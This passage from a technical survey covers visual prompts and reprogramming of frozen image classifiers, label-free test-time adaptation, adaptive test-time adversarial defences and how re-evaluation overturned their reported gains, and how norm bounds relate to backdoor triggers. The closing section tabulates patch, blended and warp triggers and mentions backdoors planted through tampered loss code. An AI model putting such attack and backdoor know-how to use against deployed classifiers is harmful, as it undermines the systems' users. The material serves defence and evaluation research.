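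The choice of label mapping can greatly affect accuracy. Bahng and colleagues trained prompts that made a ResNet-50 separate dogs from cats. Accuracy was 100 per cent when they mapped "dog" to the model's chihuahua label and "cat" to a cat label, but 62.5 per cent when they swapped the two.

A less arbitrary method runs the new pictures through the model before any training and matches each new label with the old label that the model predicts most often for its pictures. Zheng and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which this gained less than 5 per cent over a random mapping. If the model has more labels than the new task, one can also assign several old labels to each new one. CLIP needs no label mapping. The user writes "This is a photo of a" followed by each new label, and CLIP predicts the label whose text best matches the picture.

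A mapping can also be learned. *Beyond Low-Rank* (2026) jointly trains the prompt and a linear layer on the frozen model's features. This removes the arbitrary choice of mapping, but it requires access to the features, which users of an online service may lack. The results are also harder to interpret, because a linear layer can learn many tasks without any prompt. Isolating the prompt's contribution requires a comparison with the same layer trained alone.

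### How accurate visual prompts are

Bahng and colleagues compared their visual prompts with fine-tuning and with a *linear probe*, which keeps the feature extractor frozen and trains a new final layer. The table gives the mean accuracies (%) over their twelve datasets.

| Frozen model | Visual prompt | Linear probe | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 78.2 | 83.1 | 86.9 |
| ResNeXt, trained on Instagram photographs | 32.4 | 71.7 | 83.2 |
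| Big Transfer | 32.6 | 72.6 | 84.6 |
| ResNet-50 | 25.7 | 72.5 | 84.3 |

With CLIP, the prompt beat the linear probe on three datasets: satellite photographs (96.4 against 95.3 per cent), house numbers (88.4 against 65.4) and counting objects in computer-drawn scenes (81.4 against 66.0). It lost on the other nine, by up to 26.6 points on flowers. With the three ordinary classifiers, prompts did fairly well on satellite photographs in ten classes, reaching 72.5 to 85.4 per cent. On scenes in 397 classes, they reached only 1.1 to 2.6 per cent, while linear probes reached 49.5 to 58.1. Bahng and colleagues suggest that the arbitrary label mapping may explain the gap between these models and CLIP. With 397 classes, a single frame has to correct for many arbitrary label assignments.

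Tsao, Hsiung and colleagues (2024), in *When Does Visual Prompting Outperform Linear Probing for Vision-Language Models?*, later proposed a test to predict when a prompt is worth training. They started from the earlier finding that prompts do best on data unlike the model's training data. They found that the prompt dominates the features in a classifier's early layers on such data, while on familiar data the picture dominates the output and a prompt mostly interferes with it. Their test estimates how well a linear layer could fit the labels with and without a roughly simulated prompt, then compares the two likelihoods. The test took 22 to 33 seconds for CLIP on the satellite photographs, while training a linear probe took 2,370 seconds.

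Across five models, Tsao and colleagues' test picked the better method on seven to eleven of twelve datasets, depending on the model and on how they simulated the prompt. Seven out of twelve is hardly better than guessing. They also took the prompt accuracies from one earlier paper and the linear-probe accuracies from another, so differences in training may account for part of the gap they try to predict.

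Recent evidence also weakens the claim that a frozen model is safe from overfitting. *A note on data-efficient finetuning of vision foundation models* (2026) compares prompts with linear probes, full fine-tuning and LoRA, a method that trains small additions to the weights. On a dataset of textures, every prompted model classified at least 99 per cent of the training pictures correctly, but did worse on test pictures than the same model did with any of the other three methods. Bahng and colleagues used a version of that dataset with 2,820 training pictures. Their standard frame has 69,840 learned values, or about 25 for each picture, which gives it ample capacity to memorise them.

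As of October 2026, anyone with access to a model's features or weights will therefore usually get better results from a linear probe or fine-tuning than from a visual prompt. Prompts remain useful for unusual images and for people who can change only the input.

### When one perturbation suits many pictures

Zheng and colleagues use a straight-line approximation to work out when a shared perturbation can lower the average loss. Let uᵢ be the gradient of the loss on picture i with respect to its pixels, and let ū be the average of these gradients. A small perturbation ε changes the average loss by about

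ε₁ū₁ + ε₂ū₂ + … + ε_dū_d,

where d is the number of pixel values that the perturbation may change. Suppose each εⱼ can range from −1 to 1. The best choice is −1 wherever ūⱼ is positive and +1 wherever it is negative. The loss then falls by |ū₁| + |ū₂| + … + |ū_d|, the L1 norm of the average gradient. A different bound on ε calls for a different norm of ū, but the argument is the same.

The average gradient is large only if the separate gradients do not cancel. Zheng and colleagues measure this with an alignment score r, which divides the L1 norm of the average gradient by the average of the separate L1 norms. It runs from 0 to 1. Four pairs of gradients show how it behaves:

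| Picture 1 | Picture 2 | Average | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | (1, 2) | (1.5, 1.5) | 1 |
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 |
| (1, 1) | (1, −1) | (1, 0) | 0.5 |
| (1, −1) | (−1, 1) | (0, 0) | 0 |

The gradients (1, 0) and (0, 1) point in different directions, but each picture needs a change to a different pixel, so one perturbation can make both changes. The score r is 1 only if no pixel has a positive gradient in one picture and a negative gradient in another. Gradients at right angles do not always meet this condition. For example, (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, but their second components cancel. Zheng and colleagues are therefore wrong to argue, from a pair similar to (1, 0) and (0, 1), that r is always 1 when the gradients are at right angles.

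In the toy model, adding a second picture, (0.4, 0.6), makes the gradients cancel completely. The picture shows a speed limit sign, but the model gives "stop sign" a probability of 0.769. The gradient for this picture is (−4.61, +4.61), the exact opposite of the first picture's. Without clipping, no shared perturbation lowers the average loss, because any perturbation that lowers the loss on one picture raises it on the other by at least as much.

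Swapping the two labels corrects both pictures without changing a pixel. The transformation γx + β with γ = −1 and β = 1 also corrects both, by turning each picture into its negative. At the starting point γ = 1, the gradient for γ is +0.92 on both pictures, although their pixel gradients cancel. Whether the pictures' gradients agree therefore depends on the form of g as well as on the pictures and the model.

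The predicted fall in the loss is also larger for larger inputs, because it is a sum over d values. If the average gradient per value stays at 0.0001, the sum is 0.31 for a CIFAR-10 picture with 3,072 values and 15 for a picture with 150,528 values, the usual input size of an ImageNet model. A ten-class model that gives every class equal probability has a loss of only 2.3, so a fall of 15 is impossible, and the linear approximation must fail long before that.

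Zheng and colleagues tested the theory on 14 combinations of model, original task and new task. Models trained on ImageNet classified Chinese digits with 97 to 98 per cent accuracy and Arabic digits with about 90 per cent. Models trained on Chinese digits reached only 19 to 22 per cent on Arabic digits, although the two tasks look much more alike. Zheng and colleagues suggest that a model trained on a small, simple dataset learns a simple function, which limits what a perturbation can do. The size of the pattern mattered less. Reducing it from 224 to 64 pixels on each side cut one ImageNet model's accuracy on Arabic digits from 90.1 to 76.5 per cent.

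After training, alignment had a correlation of 0.98 with accuracy. Before training, the correlation was not significant, and two of the failures had the highest alignment scores, 92 and 93 per cent. Englert and Lazić object that the correlation after training is unsurprising and useless for predicting success, since by then one can simply measure the accuracy. The score therefore helps explain a result, but it doesn't help in deciding beforehand whether to train a perturbation.

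### Provable success and provable failure

Englert and Lazić proved results for a much simpler setting, in which the network has a single layer of k neurons between its d inputs and its output. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the inputs and replaces negative results with zero. The output is a weighted sum of the neurons' values, and its sign is the prediction. The new task has two classes, centred on opposite corners of a d-dimensional cube. Each sample starts as its class's corner, and each coordinate's sign is then flipped with a probability slightly below one half. Any single coordinate is therefore only weak evidence of the class, and the network must combine many.

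They first show that a network with random weights can almost always learn such a task through one perturbation added to its input, provided that the number of neurons, k, is no larger than the number of inputs, d. Some neurons push the output in the right direction for the new task, and others push it in the wrong direction. When k is no larger than d, a single perturbation can shift each neuron's sum by any chosen amount. It can therefore leave the useful neurons unchanged and push the sums of the harmful ones so far below zero that they always output zero.

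A network with three inputs shows the idea:

output = max(0, x₁) − max(0, −x₂) − 2·max(0, x₃)

The output should be positive for (1, 1, 1) and negative for (−1, −1, −1), but it is −1 for both. Adding the perturbation (0, 0, −2) silences the third neuron, which is the harmful one, and the outputs become +1 and −1. In Englert and Lazić's theorem, the expected accuracy comes arbitrarily close to 100 per cent as d grows, as long as the task doesn't become harder too quickly.

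Their second result shows that training can destroy this flexibility. Suppose the original data are *orthogonally separable*: any two examples of the same class have a positive dot product, and any two of different classes have a dot product of zero or less. If training on such data continues indefinitely in very small steps, every neuron that remains active ends up pointing in one of only two directions, one for each original class. For about half of all new tasks, no perturbation then gives an accuracy above

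½ + ½·exp(−2dτ²c²).

Here τ is the gap between one half and the probability of a flip, and c is the cosine of the angle between the new task's direction and the difference between the network's two directions. With d = 3,072, τ = 0.1 and c = −0.5, the limit is 50.00001 per cent, which is effectively guessing. With d = 100 it is 80 per cent, so the bound is weak for small inputs. Reversing the label mapping in advance only changes which half of the tasks fail. Someone who already knows the task can choose the mapping under which the theorem does not rule out success.

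These proofs do not cover deep image classifiers, which Englert and Lazić studied by experiment. Earlier attempts to reprogram untrained networks had mostly failed, and Zheng and colleagues reached only 9 to 29 per cent accuracy on digits. Englert and Lazić traced such failures to the normalisation layers, which rescale a network's internal values using averages recorded during training. An untrained network has no recorded averages, so these layers leave the values unchanged. Englert and Lazić set the averages using 50 images of random noise, froze six untrained networks, and trained perturbations for handwritten digits. Five reached between 88.8 and 91.8 per cent accuracy, and the sixth reached 72.0 per cent.

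*Model Reprogramming Demystified* (2025) instead builds its theory on dot products between the gradients of different samples, and concludes that with a fixed label mapping, success often depends on how well the model learned its original task. The untrained networks rule out a strict version of that claim, at least for easy tasks such as reading digits. Neither theory can yet predict whether a given model and dataset will work together.

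### Training without gradients

The two-query method for models that return only outputs picks a random direction Δ, with every entry +1 or −1, and measures the loss a small distance α on either side of the current θ:

estimate = [L(θ + αΔ) − L(θ − αΔ)] / 2α × Δ

The true gradient for the toy picture's pixels is (4.61, −4.61). The direction (1, −1) gives an estimate of (9.22, −9.22), twice the true gradient, and (1, 1) gives (0, 0). The average over all directions is correct, but a single estimate can be far off. The noise grows with the number of parameters, because every parameter's estimate also contains the effects of all the others. In experiments on eleven datasets, *ZIP* (2025) found that prompt training with estimated gradients got worse as the prompt grew.

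Measuring each of the 69,840 values in the standard frame separately would take 139,680 queries per picture for one update. The two-query method takes only two, but it needs many more updates. It would make a million queries on the schedule that Zheng and colleagues used with true gradients, which was 100 passes over 5,000 pictures.

Researchers have tried several ways of reducing the noise or the cost. BlackVIP, described by Xiao and colleagues, trains a small network to produce a separate prompt for each picture. It also smooths the estimates from one update to the next, a technique that *Adapting in the Dark* (2026) tests with 16 queries per picture and no labels. *Prime Once, then Reprogram Locally* (2026) reports that repeated querying remains expensive and can be unstable, and that a rival method that uses a language model as the optimiser can cost over 100 dollars in fees per run.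 Its own method queries the service once to train the final layer of a local model, then learns the prompt with the local model's true gradients. The method's performance is limited by how well the local model approximates the service.

A transformation can also be trained without estimating gradients. In *Whispering to a Blackbox*, Samandarov, Ismoiljonov and colleagues (2026) trained a network to clean up pictures of text for EasyOCR, a text-recognition program that they kept frozen, using only its outputs. They first taught the network to restore damaged text pictures. Then they ran it on 5,000 pictures with five random starting points each, and had EasyOCR read the result after each of five steps, for a total of 125,000 readings. They kept about 1,000 results that EasyOCR read better than the original, and trained the network to reproduce them. Finally, they used reinforcement learning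 to strengthen the changes that earned higher scores. The scores compare EasyOCR's reading with the true text, so the method still depends on labels.

The *character error rate*, which counts wrong, missing and extra characters relative to the length of the true text, fell from 0.772 to 0.691. The best standard image filter tested, a contrast adjustment, reached 0.714 without any training. The learned network's error rate was 0.024 lower than the filter's, but it took about 60 hours of computing on graphics processors, and EasyOCR still made about 69 errors for every 100 characters. Samandarov and colleagues also say that no pixel changes by more than 0.1, but their published formula applies that limit to each of the five steps separately, which allows a total change of up to 0.5.

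## Training the transformation when there are no labels

Training the transformation on the unlabelled images that a deployed model receives is a form of *test-time adaptation*. It requires a substitute loss that can be computed from those images and the frozen model. The method works only if lowering this loss also improves the predictions, which it often does not.

### Four substitutes for a label

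In the formulas below, p is the list of probabilities that the frozen model gives for the transformed picture g(x), and p_c is the probability of class c.

*Entropy* measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the classes:

H(p) = −Σ_c p_c ln p_c

With two classes, entropy is 0.69 for an even split, 0.33 for probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and zero for complete certainty. Minimising entropy makes predictions more confident. This helps if the model's confident predictions are usually right, but Niu and colleagues warn that it can reinforce confident mistakes when the shift is severe.

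A *pseudo-label* is the model's own prediction, which the optimiser treats as the correct label. If k is the class with the largest probability, the loss is

−ln p_k.

If a pseudo-label is wrong, training on it reinforces the mistake, so some methods take pseudo-labels from the predictions for similar earlier images or from another model.

*Agreement across augmented views* uses K altered copies of a picture, such as crops or mirror images. If p⁽ⁱ⁾ is the prediction for copy i, the loss is the entropy of the average prediction:

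H((p⁽¹⁾ + … + p⁽ᴷ⁾) / K)

Suppose one copy gets probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gets 0.1 and 0.9. Each prediction has an entropy of 0.33, but their average is an even split, with an entropy of 0.69. So the loss is low only if the predictions are confident and consistent. Agreement is weak evidence of correctness, though, if the model makes the same mistake on every copy.

A *self-supervised task* is a problem whose answer comes from the picture itself, such as finding the angle of a rotation or filling in a hidden part. *Contrastive learning* is a common example. Its loss for two altered copies of the same picture, with features zᵢ and zⱼ, is

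−ln [exp(cos(zᵢ, zⱼ)/τ) / Σ_k exp(cos(zᵢ, z_k)/τ)].

Here cos is the cosine similarity, the sum runs over the other copies in the batch, and τ is a fixed temperature. The loss is low when copies of the same picture have similar features and copies of different pictures do not.

Losses based on entropy, pseudo-labels or agreement across views need only the frozen model and the new pictures. A self-supervised task usually needs source data too, because an ordinary classifier has no output for rotation angles or contrastive features, so someone has to train an extra network for the task. Tsai and colleagues trained theirs on clean pictures from the classifier's original dataset. Niu and colleagues describe other methods with a similar requirement, including those that match the new pictures' features to statistics saved from the training data. A user without clean reference data can apply these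 methods only if the model's supplier provides the extra network, statistics or other parts they need.

### How a shared transformation can correct a mistake

Without labels, training can still correct a wrong prediction if several pictures share the same transformation. For example, the toy model from the first section might be given three pictures of stop signs. Two are clear, with the pixels (0.35, 0.65), and the model gives "stop" a probability of 0.858 for each. The third is unclear, with the pixels (0.525, 0.475), and the model gives "stop" a probability of 0.426, so it predicts "speed limit". If the unclear picture had its own perturbation, its pseudo-label would be "speed limit" and training would make the model more confident in its mistake.

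Now all three pictures share the perturbation (−t, +t). Raising t from 0 to 0.05 increases the "stop" score by 0.6 relative to the "speed limit" score in every picture. The unclear picture's probability of "stop" rises to 0.574, which corrects the prediction.

Whether training raises t depends on the loss. Mummadi and colleagues compared entropy and pseudo-labels with two losses of their own:

hard likelihood ratio: −ln [p_k / (1 − p_k)]
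soft likelihood ratio: −Σ_c p_c ln [p_c / (1 − p_c)]

The table shows how fast each loss falls as t, the relative score for "stop", rises. A positive figure means the picture pushes t up, towards the correct answer.

| Loss | Each clear picture | Unclear picture | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-label | +0.14 | −0.43 | −0.14 |
| Entropy | +0.22 | −0.07 | +0.37 |
| Hard likelihood ratio | +1.00 | −1.00 | +1.00 |
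| Soft likelihood ratio | +1.15 | −0.30 | +2.01 |

With pseudo-labels, the unclear picture outweighs the two clear ones and t moves in the wrong direction. Entropy does better here, but its gradient also shrinks as the model approaches certainty. A picture with a probability of 0.99 would contribute only +0.05, less than the unclear picture's opposing 0.07. Mummadi and colleagues designed the likelihood ratios to keep the gradient large for pictures the model classifies confidently. None of the four losses depends on whether those confident predictions are right. If the model had misclassified the two clear pictures, the likelihood ratios would have pushed the third towards the same mistake.

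The likelihood ratios have no minimum, so an optimiser that can change the model can keep lowering them by scaling up all the scores. Mummadi and colleagues prevented this by freezing the network's top layers.

All four losses are also low if the model confidently gives every picture the same label. To discourage this *collapse*, Mummadi and colleagues added a diversity term,

Σ_c p̄_c ln (p̄_c / u_c),

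where p̄ is a running average of the model's predictions and u is the expected share of each class. The term is zero when the two match. They assumed that all classes were equally common, which can be badly wrong for a real stream of pictures.

Their experiments show how quickly collapse can happen. They used ImageNet-C, a set of ImageNet photographs with 15 types of artificial corruption at five strengths. On pictures with severely reduced contrast, a ResNet-50 classified 5.4 per cent correctly. Tent, an earlier method that minimises entropy by adjusting the model's normalisation layers, raised this to 27.5 per cent after one pass over the pictures, but accuracy fell to 1.3 per cent after five. With the soft likelihood ratio and the diversity term, accuracy was 50.7 per cent after five passes.

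### Three systems and their results

Mummadi and colleagues used the same label-free loss to train the small network in front of their classifier. The network helped most with random black and white specks. Adapting the normalisation layers alone gave 43.9 per cent accuracy, and adding the network raised it to 64.1 per cent, compared with 61.3 per cent when they trained the normalisation layers on the true labels. For this corruption, a suitable form of transformation improved accuracy more than labels did. The gain for reduced contrast was about four points, and the network did not lower accuracy by more than 0.11 points on any corruption.

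On ordinary ImageNet pictures, which needed no correction, adapting with Mummadi and colleagues' loss functions lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 2.5 points. A user who doesn't know whether the inputs have shifted therefore risks a small drop in accuracy.

The Convolutional Visual Prompt of Tsai and colleagues keeps the classifier frozen and adjusts a small kernel to lower the contrastive loss, typically in five steps for each batch of 16 pictures. The kernel lowered the error rate on corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures, while adjusting individual pixels freely barely changed it. To find out why, Tsai and colleagues ran both methods for up to 30 steps on pictures with mild random noise. Adjusting the pixels with no norm bound sharply reduced the contrastive loss but did not improve accuracy. With the kernel, accuracy rose from 39.5 per cent to 51.1 after one step, 56.1 after five and 59.6 after twenty.

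Free pixels can lower the contrastive loss in many ways unrelated to removing the noise. A kernel rules out many of these because it has few weights and cannot add a new texture to a blank area. The kernel also did better on ImageNet-R, a collection of drawings, paintings and other renderings of ImageNet objects. Free pixels raised the error rate there from 63.8 to 68.9 per cent, while a 5 by 5 kernel lowered it to 63.1.

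The choice of self-supervised task mattered less. At the highest corruption strength on ImageNet-C, accuracy rose from 17.6 per cent to 18.0 with a rotation task, 19.5 with the contrastive loss and 19.9 with a task that fills in hidden parts of the image.

Simple changes to the model often worked better than the kernel. On the corrupted CIFAR-10 images, replacing the averages stored in the normalisation layers with those of the current batch cut the error rate from 58.2 to 38.5 per cent. The kernel alone cut it to 52.4 per cent, and using both cut it to 37.4 per cent. On ImageNet-R, however, the new averages raised the error rate to 67.3 per cent. The kernel's improvements were smaller but more consistent.

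In *VPA*, Sun, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) trained token prompts rather than pixel patterns, using three losses. On the most strongly corrupted ImageNet-C pictures, the unaided model had an error rate of 49.1 per cent. A loss based on agreement across views, with a new prompt for each picture, lowered it to 47.3 per cent. An entropy loss, with a prompt carried over from batch to batch, lowered it to 46.5 per cent.

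Pseudo-labels did much better, with an error rate of 36.6 per cent. Sun and colleagues stored the features and predictions of earlier pictures, then averaged the predictions of the 11 most similar to each new picture to make its pseudo-label. They trained the prompt so that the model predicted this label for a heavily altered copy of the picture. Earlier pictures were useful because they all had the same corruption. On more varied test sets, Sun and colleagues reset the prompt for each picture or batch and did not use stored predictions. Average accuracy on three difficult sets rose from 57.6 per cent to at most 58.4 with entropy, and to 59.3 with agreement across views. In a test on drawings, paintings and other kinds of pictures, pseudo-labels raised accuracy from 48.0 to 50.5 per cent. Sun and colleagues report this gain of 2.5 percentage points as 5.2 per cent, which is the relative increase.

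One of their failed variants added learned values to the internal representation of each part of the picture instead of inserting extra tokens. With agreement across views, it reached only 58.1 per cent on the three difficult sets. The method fitted the values to randomly cropped copies, then added them to the uncropped original, where the same positions held different content. A learned pixel pattern could have the same problem.

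### The place of input adaptation in 2026

The results above date from 2021 to 2023 and are weak evidence of how well current methods perform. In a 2026 survey, Niu and colleagues list five things a system can adapt: the input, a few of the model's parameters, added parameters such as prompts, most or all of the model, and an external memory. They recommend changing only as much as the expected shift requires, and find that larger updates are not always better. Input adaptation can treat each image separately, which makes it less sensitive to batch size and order.

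Most of the survey's main examples of input adaptation use *diffusion models*, image generators that turn noise into a picture step by step, to restore a damaged picture. Others adjust the picture's frequencies, and a method called Lens changes the camera's settings before it takes the picture. None of these is a learned perturbation or frame. Diffusion restoration relies on a generator trained on source data, and it can lower accuracy. When Sun and colleagues tested one such method, DDA, the model's accuracy fell from 57.6 to 50.1 per cent on the three difficult sets and from 81.2 to 77.2 per cent on ordinary ImageNet pictures. Niu and colleagues also cite work in which restored pictures still did not match what the classifier had learned, so the researchers fine-tuned the classifier on synthetic pictures, which meant it was no longer frozen.

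### Raising confidence to resist an attack

Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2021), in *Combating Adversaries with Anti-Adversaries*, proposed countering adversarial attacks by pushing each picture in the opposite direction before the model classifies it. Their Anti-Adversary layer knows neither the correct class nor whether anyone has attacked the picture, so it uses a pseudo-label. If k is the class that the model predicts for x, the layer looks for

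γ = the ζ that minimises −ln p_k(x + ζ),

and the model then classifies x + γ. The software starts with γ = 0 and takes two steps, each of which changes every pixel value by 0.15 in the direction that raises confidence in k. A value can therefore change by up to 0.3, almost ten times the 8/255 (about 0.03) allowed to the attacker in the tests.

Alfarra and colleagues added the layer to a CIFAR-10 classifier already trained to resist attacks. With the layer, its accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, rose from 60.5 to 79.2 per cent, while its accuracy on clean pictures stayed at 88.3 per cent.

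However, a layer that solved its minimisation exactly could not correct a single prediction. Assume that at least one allowed change, possibly no change at all, gives class k a probability above one half. Then:

1. The exact solution γ gives k the highest probability that any allowed change can, so p_k(x + γ) is above one half.
2. The probabilities add up to 1, so every other class is below one half and k remains the prediction.

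The assumption is necessary if there are more than two classes. For example, changing the probabilities from (0.40, 0.35, 0.25) to (0.45, 0.50, 0.05) raises confidence in the first class but makes the second class the prediction. The real layer takes only two approximate steps, so it can also change a prediction. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) report in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* that such changes were rare and stopped when they made the steps smaller.

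A picture that the model already misclassifies therefore keeps its wrong label, usually with higher confidence. The 18.7-point gain in accuracy must have come from attacks that failed to find such pictures.

### Why the defences appeared to work

Many attacks follow the gradient of the loss or estimate it from the model's probabilities. The Anti-Adversary layer pushes the model's confidence close to 100% on nearly every picture. In a two-class model, for example, if the score for k exceeds the other class's score by 20, the loss is about 0.000000002. 32-bit arithmetic can round both the loss and its gradient to zero. The attack then has no direction to follow, even if a very small change to the picture would fool the model.

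Croce and colleagues tested this explanation with RayS, an attack that uses only the predicted label. After 10,000 queries per picture, accuracy was 66.6 per cent both with and without the layer. They also attacked the undefended model and tested both versions on the resulting pictures, where each scored 63.7 per cent.

They re-evaluated nine defences that run an optimisation or other repeated calculation for each input. Seven of them modify the input image, and several use the same signals as the systems above. The table gives accuracy (%) on attacked CIFAR-10 images, with pixel changes of up to 8/255. The last column shows how many times longer a prediction takes.

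| What the defence does to the picture | Reported | Re-measured | Model alone | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raises confidence in the predicted class (Anti-Adversary) | 79.2 | 66.6 | 66.6 | 8× |
| Lowers confidence in all classes | 65.7 | 61.0 | 63.0 | 46× |
| Makes predictions for two views agree | 51.0 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 518× |
| Lowers a contrastive loss | 63.8 | 58.4 | 59.4 | 407× |
| Lowers a separate detector's suspicion of an attack | 52.7 | 43.8 | 49.3 | 40× |
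| Lowers the suspicion of a detector trained with the classifier | 65.1 | 12.6 | 7.7 | 4× |
| Removes noise with a generative model | 69.7 | 33.7 | 0.0 | 176× |

None of the four defences applied to an already robust model improved it, and three made it worse. The generative model added 33.7 points to a classifier with no resistance, but the best robust models in the table exceed 60 per cent without any defence at test time.

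Weak tests caused much of the overestimation. Several defences were tested on pictures altered to fool the undefended model. AutoAttack returns the original picture when it fails to fool a model, so when the undefended model was already robust, most of the "attacked" pictures were clean. In Croce and colleagues' reproduction of this kind of test, the contrastive defence had an accuracy of 67.0 per cent. Accuracy fell to 63.9 per cent with the strongest perturbations found, whether or not they had fooled the undefended model, and to 58.4 per cent when the attack targeted the complete defence.

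Attacking the complete defence requires a gradient through many optimisation steps, and that gradient may vanish or not exist. Croce and colleagues often approximated the gradient by treating the defence as if it returned the picture unchanged. For the defence based on agreement between views, they averaged the gradients from the successive pictures it produced. That attack reduced accuracy to 3.7 per cent.

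The defence that lowers confidence in all classes, a *counterattack*, uses 20 steps of an ordinary attack method to raise the sum of the losses for every class, within the same bound of 8/255. Its developers expected misclassified pictures to have stronger gradients, which would make wrong predictions easier to change than correct ones. Unlike the Anti-Adversary layer, a counterattack can in principle change predictions, including from correct to wrong. In this test, the model did better without it.

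### The case for the Anti-Adversary layer

Alfarra and colleagues anticipated part of the criticism. They acknowledge that any picture that fools the original model also fools the defended one, and that an attacker with full knowledge can exploit this. But they argue that such attackers are the least realistic kind, because many online services reveal only a model's outputs. If two models do equally well against the strongest attacks, the one that better resists attacks using only its outputs is preferable.

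The layer worked well against such attacks. NES, which estimates gradients from the model's outputs, cut an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy from 93.7 to 4.8 per cent with 10,000 queries. With the layer, accuracy was 72.7 per cent under attack and still 93.7 per cent on clean pictures.

They also give a theoretical argument based on SimBA, an attack that tries small random steps and keeps those that raise the loss. Suppose the layer reverses part of each step, leaving a fraction c. For small steps, the attacker then needs about 1/c times as many queries, or twice as many if c is one half. If the layer reverses the whole step, the attack fails. The proof assumes that the layer shifts the input along the same line as the attacker's step, which the actual layer need not do.

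The RayS result weakens this case because RayS is also an attack that uses only a model's outputs. The layer helps only against attackers who rely on the probabilities and do not switch to a method that needs only labels. A service could also return only labels, without the extra computation.

Croce and colleagues suggest that the extra computation in a test-time defence could still become an advantage if it forced the attacker to compute even more. Their tests also allow for attackers who control one picture in a batch or the whole batch. Any transformation that learns from its test stream can be manipulated by anyone who can put pictures into that stream.

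## Limits on the size of the change and what they exclude

Training can lower its loss through changes unrelated to the fault in the picture, as it did when Tsai and colleagues let it adjust pixels freely. Limiting the norm of the change to δ rules out the largest of these changes. The limit may also help against a backdoor, because g cannot add a trigger whose norm exceeds δ. The choice of norm and the value of δ determine how many triggers this excludes.

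### How software enforces a bound

The usual method is *projection*, the last step of the update worked through for the toy stop sign. The nearest allowed change depends on the norm. Take the change (0.30, −0.05, 0.02) to three pixel values:

- For an L∞ bound of 0.1, the software clips each number to the range from −0.1 to 0.1, which gives (0.10, −0.05, 0.02).
- For an L2 bound of 0.1, it divides the bound by the length of the change, 0.305, and multiplies every number by the result. This gives (0.098, −0.016, 0.007).
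- For an L0 bound of 1, it keeps the largest number and sets the others to zero, which gives (0.30, 0, 0). Alternatively, a mask can fix in advance which values may change.

The software then clips the transformed picture to the range from 0 to 1. The original values already lie in that range, so clipping can only move a value closer to its original and never breaks the bound.

Projection is simple for a sample-specific perturbation, where the learned numbers are the change itself. A small network's parameters change each picture differently, so the software can instead limit the output by computing g(x) − x, clipping it and adding it back to x. Clipped values have a gradient of zero and no longer contribute to training. A penalty in the loss avoids this problem but doesn't guarantee that the change stays within the limit, because a large enough fall in the rest of the loss can outweigh the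 penalty. Wei and colleagues define their bound on g(x) − x, so it applies to any form of g, and set it to 0.1 in L∞ in their experiments.

### Limits for warps and frames

A pixel norm is a poor measure of a warp because it depends on the picture as much as on the movement. Shifting a 32 by 32 picture with a black left half and a white right half by one pixel changes a column of 96 values by 1, so the L∞ norm is 1 and the L2 norm is 9.8. For the same shift on a smooth ramp from black to white, the L∞ norm is 0.03 and the L2 norm is about 1.8. On a plain grey picture, both are zero. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues also object that a one-pixel shift can produce a large L2 distance although people see the same picture.

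With bilinear sampling, moving the source position by a tenth of a pixel across an edge between black and white changes the value by 0.1. An L∞ bound of 0.1 therefore limits movement there to a tenth of a pixel, but allows any movement within an area of even colour. The bound would prevent a warp from correcting the camera that shifts every picture by one pixel.

Warps need limits on the movement itself. A displacement limit, as in *Pareto Adversarial Robustness*, caps how far each pixel can move, and the software can enforce it by shortening any movement that is too long. *Joint Adversarial Training* (2019) uses a more general version that restricts the optimiser to an allowed set of flow fields. A smoothness limit caps the differences between the movements of neighbouring pixels. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the flow attack of Xiao, Zhu and colleagues with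 a fixed smoothness limit instead of the penalty they used.

A warp needs limits on both displacement and smoothness, or a form that is smooth by construction, such as a coarse grid of control points. A displacement limit of one pixel still lets neighbouring pixels swap places, and a smoothness limit alone lets the whole picture slide out of view.

Visual prompts like Bahng and colleagues' have no norm bound, so only their area limits the change. With their 30-pixel frame, the L2 norm can reach 264, the square root of the number of values in the frame (69,840). An L∞ bound of 0.1 on the whole picture allows an L2 norm of at most 39. The frame can make a much larger change, but it cannot alter the centre of the picture.

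That offers little protection against patch triggers, which attackers often put in a corner. *BaDExpert* (2023) uses a 3 by 3 patch in the bottom right corner, and *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset* (2023) uses a 2 by 2 square in the upper left. Scaled down to a 32 by 32 image, Bahng and colleagues' frame would be about four pixels wide and cover both positions.

### Which triggers fit

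*An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) applies the Blended formula, with a blending ratio λ, only within a mask that sets the trigger's position, so the same formula covers patches and blended triggers. If the mask covers n values, the change has an L0 norm of at most n, an L∞ norm of at most λ and an L2 norm of at most λ√n. A patch has a small n and a λ of 1, while Blended has a small λ and covers the whole picture.

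On a 32 by 32 colour picture, an L∞ bound of 0.1 allows an L2 norm of up to 0.1 × √3,072 = 5.54. The table compares common triggers with that L∞ bound and with an L2 bound of 5.54. The SIG figures describe the trigger before any clipping at black or white.

| Trigger | Values changed | Largest change | L2 norm | Within L∞ of 0.1? | Within L2 of 5.54? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 3 | up to 1 | up to 1.73 | No | Yes |
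| 2 by 2 patch | 12 | up to 1 | up to 3.46 | No | Yes |
| 3 by 3 patch | 27 | up to 1 | up to 5.20 | No | Yes |
| Blended, ratio 0.1 | up to 3,072 | up to 0.1 | up to 5.54 | Yes | Yes |
| Blended, ratio 0.2 | up to 3,072 | up to 0.2 | up to 11.1 | Rarely | Usually |
| SIG, Δ = 20 | 2,688 | 0.078 | 3.07 | Yes | Yes |
| SIG, Δ = 30 | 2,688 | 0.118 | 4.61 | No | Yes |
| SIG, Δ = 40 | 2,688 | 0.157 | 6.15 | No | No |
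| WaNet | Varies | about 0.5 at sharp edges | Varies | Rarely | Varies |

The L∞ bound excludes full-contrast patches unless the picture already has nearly the right colours there. The L2 bound admits all of these patches. Even the smallest patch can be enough for a backdoor. In *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020) planted single-pixel backdoors in ImageNet models by tampering with the code that computes the training loss.

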